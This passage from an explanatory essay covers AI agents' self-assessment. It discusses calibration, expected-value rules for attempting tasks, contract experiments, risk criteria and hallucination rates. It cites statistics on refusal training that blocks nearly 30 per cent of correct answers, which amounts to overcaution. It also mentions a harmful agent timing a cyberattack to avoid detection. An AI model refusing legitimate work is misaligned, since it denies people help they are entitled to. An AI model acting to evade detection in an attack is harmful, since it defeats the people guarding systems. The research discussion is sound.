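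The second view gets some support from uncertainty that the untrained agent didn't express. Hathidara measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words, a sign of uncertainty that can't be read from the text alone. Before training, this signal predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments, with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the signal had become misleading. A developer relying on such a signal would need to retest it whenever the model changed.

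The first view may be useful when an agent changes direction. If the agent recorded which approach each confidence rating referred to, much as MIDCA records its reasoning, it could discard the rating when it abandoned that approach. MIDCA's designers also wanted agents to hand over goals before planning, and recognising hard tasks would be enough for that. None of these studies tested an agent with an explicit model of its own reasoning.

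On the fourth view, agents' weak foresight about their attempts is a reason to check the results. Another language model is a limited substitute for a sound check. When GLM-5.2 picked the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on each TBLite task, its choices were correct 65 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect checker would have reached 85 per cent. Agreement among models can be even less reliable. In 87 per cent of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models agreed before an attempt on whether it would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

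Tests and error messages can provide a more independent check while the agent is still working. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that programming agents often overlook their mistakes but recover because this feedback exposes them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen get less of this feedback, and tend to notice that something is wrong but stay stuck. Checks can't fully replace foresight, because they cover only work the agent has already done. Agents still need to forecast when deciding whether to start a task, and the part of forecasting they currently do best is recognising hard tasks.

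## Do agents act on what they know about their limits?

An agent can correctly predict that it will fail at a task and still attempt it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring worked but its control failed. The agents that attempted almost every impossible planning task may have had no doubts, or they may have had doubts and not acted on them. Better self-assessment would help only in the first case.

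Doubt can guide a model's behaviour, at least in small models. Gemma 2, for example, refused to answer when researchers strengthened its unknown-name feature. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, conclude that monitoring signals often don't regulate what a model does, and that the evidence for control is thinner than the evidence for monitoring. To test control, researchers need a standard for what an agent should do when it has a given chance of success.

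### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose success brings a gain *G*, failure brings a loss *L*, and declining brings nothing. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected value of an attempt is:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive when:

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the agent should attempt any task it is more likely than not to complete. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs a probability of success above 0.9. The table applies the rule to the block-stacking agent, using the rates in its camera log and a gain of 1.

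| Plan | Chance of success | Expected value, loss of 1 | Expected value, loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stacks on flat tops | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Eight stacks on flat tops | 0.82 | 0.63 | −0.83 |
| Two on flat tops, one on a rounded top | 0.29 | −0.43 | −6.15 |

Declining is often worth something, because the agent can hand the goal to another agent or ask a person. If that alternative is worth *d*, the threshold rises to (*L* + *d*) ÷ (*L* + *G*). For example, if *L* and *G* are both 1 and *d* is 0.5, the agent should attempt the task alone only if its chance of success is above 0.75.

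The rule needs accurate probabilities, even when an agent discriminates well between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. The agent in the earlier example states 0.9 before its four successes and 0.7 before its six failures. If each success gained one point and each failure lost one, it would accept all ten tasks and end up two points down. If each failure lost four points instead, its threshold would be 0.8, so it would accept only the four good tasks and finish four points up. It would do better with the larger penalty because the threshold would happen to fall between its two ratings.

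### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions by offering language models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. Each model received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier offers, programs and results, but it learned the outcomes only of contracts it had accepted. The researchers told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

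The researchers chose the exercises so that half were within the models' ability. They drew on 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They then made one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable exercises. They later adjusted the selection for two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as one that declined them all. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine.

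Every model was overconfident and stayed so after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and cut its acceptance rate sharply, to the ideal of about half by the fifth contract. Only the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make much more money. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

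These models mostly improved by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling the good ones from the bad. Their AUROC rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't rise at all. It may seem odd that declining more should pay when discrimination stays the same, but the average profit per contract is:

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every task earns ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. One that accepts 70 per cent of the solvable tasks and 30 per cent of the unsolvable ones earns ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, or 20 cents per contract. A model that couldn't tell them apart would accept equal shares of both and earn nothing, however strict it was. The Sonnet models must therefore have had a useful signal from the start, and learned from their failures to set a suitable threshold for it.

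A developer could also set the threshold outside the model. A program could use a record of the model's estimates and results to find the threshold that would have earned the most, then decline everything below it. It could do this even for a model like GPT-4.1 that doesn't learn from its failures.

### Consistent choices based on inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' choices made sense given the probabilities they stated. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made or lost so far, and found the cut-off in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models acted on their estimates, and did badly because the estimates were too high.

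The cut-offs also indicate how a model weighs losses against gains. Suppose a model that has broken even accepts a contract only if it rates its chance above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 it should be indifferent, so:

0.6 × value of a dollar won = 0.4 × value of a dollar lost

Losing a dollar then counts 1.5 times as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, though most became less so after losing more than two dollars.

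Barkan and colleagues showed that the models' decisions were consistent, but their test was too weak to support calling those decisions approximately rational. They checked that each model's implied preferences favoured more money over less, and any cut-off between 0 and 1 would pass that check.

The apparent risk aversion has another possible explanation. A model that has failed on half the contracts it gave an 80 per cent chance of success has good reason to turn down the next such contract, even if it is indifferent to risk. It may have corrected its decision without correcting its stated confidence. In many of the large models, acceptance fell much more than stated confidence, which fits both explanations equally well.

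The format could also have encouraged consistency, because the model wrote its probability immediately before its decision. Without that prompt, it might not have estimated its chances at all. Similarly, van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use their ability to reason about other people's beliefs only when the situation looks like a test of it.

Good judgement about when to act would also make a harmful agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where one failed action can lead to detection. They thought overconfidence limited this risk in the models they tested, but warned that calibration could improve quickly. The newest models in their study, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old.

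### Adjusting to the cost of an error

An agent that must choose between two answers can still be careful about which error it risks. Servajean and Servajean tested this with the same three models and text-classification tasks they had used to measure the M-ratio. They ran each task with no mention of risk, with a warning that one answer was high-risk, and with the same warning about the other answer.

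They measured caution by the *criterion*, *c*, the point on the scale of evidence at which a model switches from one answer to the other. Suppose an agent judges whether a block is rounded from a measurement of its curvature, with a *d′* of 2. If *c* is 0, midway between the averages for flat and rounded blocks, the agent recognises 84 per cent of rounded tops and wrongly calls 16 per cent of flat ones rounded. If someone warns it that calling a rounded top "flat" could bring down a tower, it should demand stronger evidence before answering "flat". With *c* moved to −0.6, it recognises about 95 per cent of rounded tops but also rejects about 34 per cent of the good, flat blocks.

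GPT-5 adjusted in the right direction on all three tasks. Its criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 also became more cautious in most comparisons, but for each model, the warning made no statistically significant difference in one comparison.

The size of the adjustment matters as well as its direction. If both shapes are equally common and one error is nine times as bad as the other, the best criterion lies ln(9) ÷ *d′* from the midpoint, which is 1.1 for a *d′* of 2. At that point, the probability that the risky answer is right is exactly 0.9, as the rule for attempting a task requires. Servajean and Servajean did not compare the models' shifts with such an ideal, so a model could have passed their test while shifting its criterion far too much or far too little.

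The models also could not decline to answer. Servajean and Servajean propose adding that option and varying the stated risk. They also point to the Eleusis benchmark, a card game in which a model looks for a hidden rule. Each extra card gives the model more evidence but lowers its score. A wrong guess also lowers the score, so the model has to judge when it knows enough to guess. The benchmark's creator found that models' play ranged from reckless to cautious.

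### How often leading models guess

For factual questions, there is a large test that does allow a model to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that compares AI models, covers subjects including law, health, business and software. It reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59 per cent therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, instead of declining or answering in part. It doesn't mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false.

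That was the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55 per cent. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In October, Carbon at high effort had the best overall score on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

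In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Evidently, a model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. The 51 per cent isn't comparable with the November figures, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

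### Why a low rate can mislead

After the two Gemini models, the lowest rate on the current version of the test is 8 per cent, from LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. On the earlier version, the lowest was 1 per cent, from the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly every question, even if it can't tell which answers it knows.

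A high rate doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge either. For example, a perfectly calibrated agent might face 100 questions, with a 0.95 chance of being right on each of 70 questions, 0.6 on each of 20 and 0.1 on each of the other 10. The table shows its expected results under four policies. The last two columns add one point for each right answer and subtract one or nine points, respectively, for each wrong one.

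| When the agent answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 79.5 | 20.5 | 0 | 100% | 59 | −105 |
| If its chance is above 0.5 | 78.5 | 11.5 | 10 | 53% | 67 | −25 |
| If its chance is above 0.9 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 | 10% | 63 | 35 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The agent knows the same amount about itself in every row, but its rate ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. With a penalty of 1, the best policy gives a rate of 53 per cent, because the agent should answer the questions on which it has a 0.6 chance of being correct, and 40 per cent of those answers will be wrong.

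Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar profile. At maximum effort it leads the test, with 79 per cent of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12 per cent wrong. That would put its hallucination rate at around 57 per cent, although it is right on roughly 87 per cent of the questions it attempts. A well-calibrated model would produce about the same figures, but they don't show that Fable is well calibrated.

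The rate also can't separate failures of monitoring from failures of control. A model may answer wrongly because it fails to detect that its answer is doubtful, as with the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, or because it detects this and answers anyway. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the model's confidence in each answer as well as whether it gives that answer.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

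Many tests score a model by the share of questions it gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so *L* and the threshold for answering are 0. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. In the table, the agent that always answers gets the most questions right, so a ranking by accuracy would put it first despite its 20.5 errors.

A penalty for errors removes this incentive. If a right answer earns one point, an examiner who wants models to answer only above a probability *t* should set the penalty at:

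penalty = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test with a penalty of 1 and no points for abstaining. This scoring suits questions where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. A model tuned for it would answer too readily for a user whom errors harm more.

The same arithmetic applies to training, where a model rewarded only for right answers gains no reward by declining to answer. Training on human feedback can add to the problem. Van Duijn and colleagues report that it worsened GPT-4's calibration, possibly because reward models tend to score confident responses higher.

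Training that rewards abstention helps, but imperfectly. The model that Fu and colleagues (2026) trained this way still did not abstain on many of the questions it would get wrong. The refusal training of Cheang and colleagues (2025) stopped 82 per cent of near-guesses, but also 29.5 per cent of the right answers.

Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often the model would otherwise be wrong. The trained model refuses 29.5 of every 100 questions it would have answered correctly, and 82 per cent of those it would have answered wrongly. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the training breaks even when the model would otherwise make about 36 errors per 100 right answers. Fable 5.2 makes only about 15, so if the same refusal rates applied to it, the training would do more harm than good. If an error did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, the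 break-even point would fall to four errors per 100 right answers, and the same training would be well worth having.
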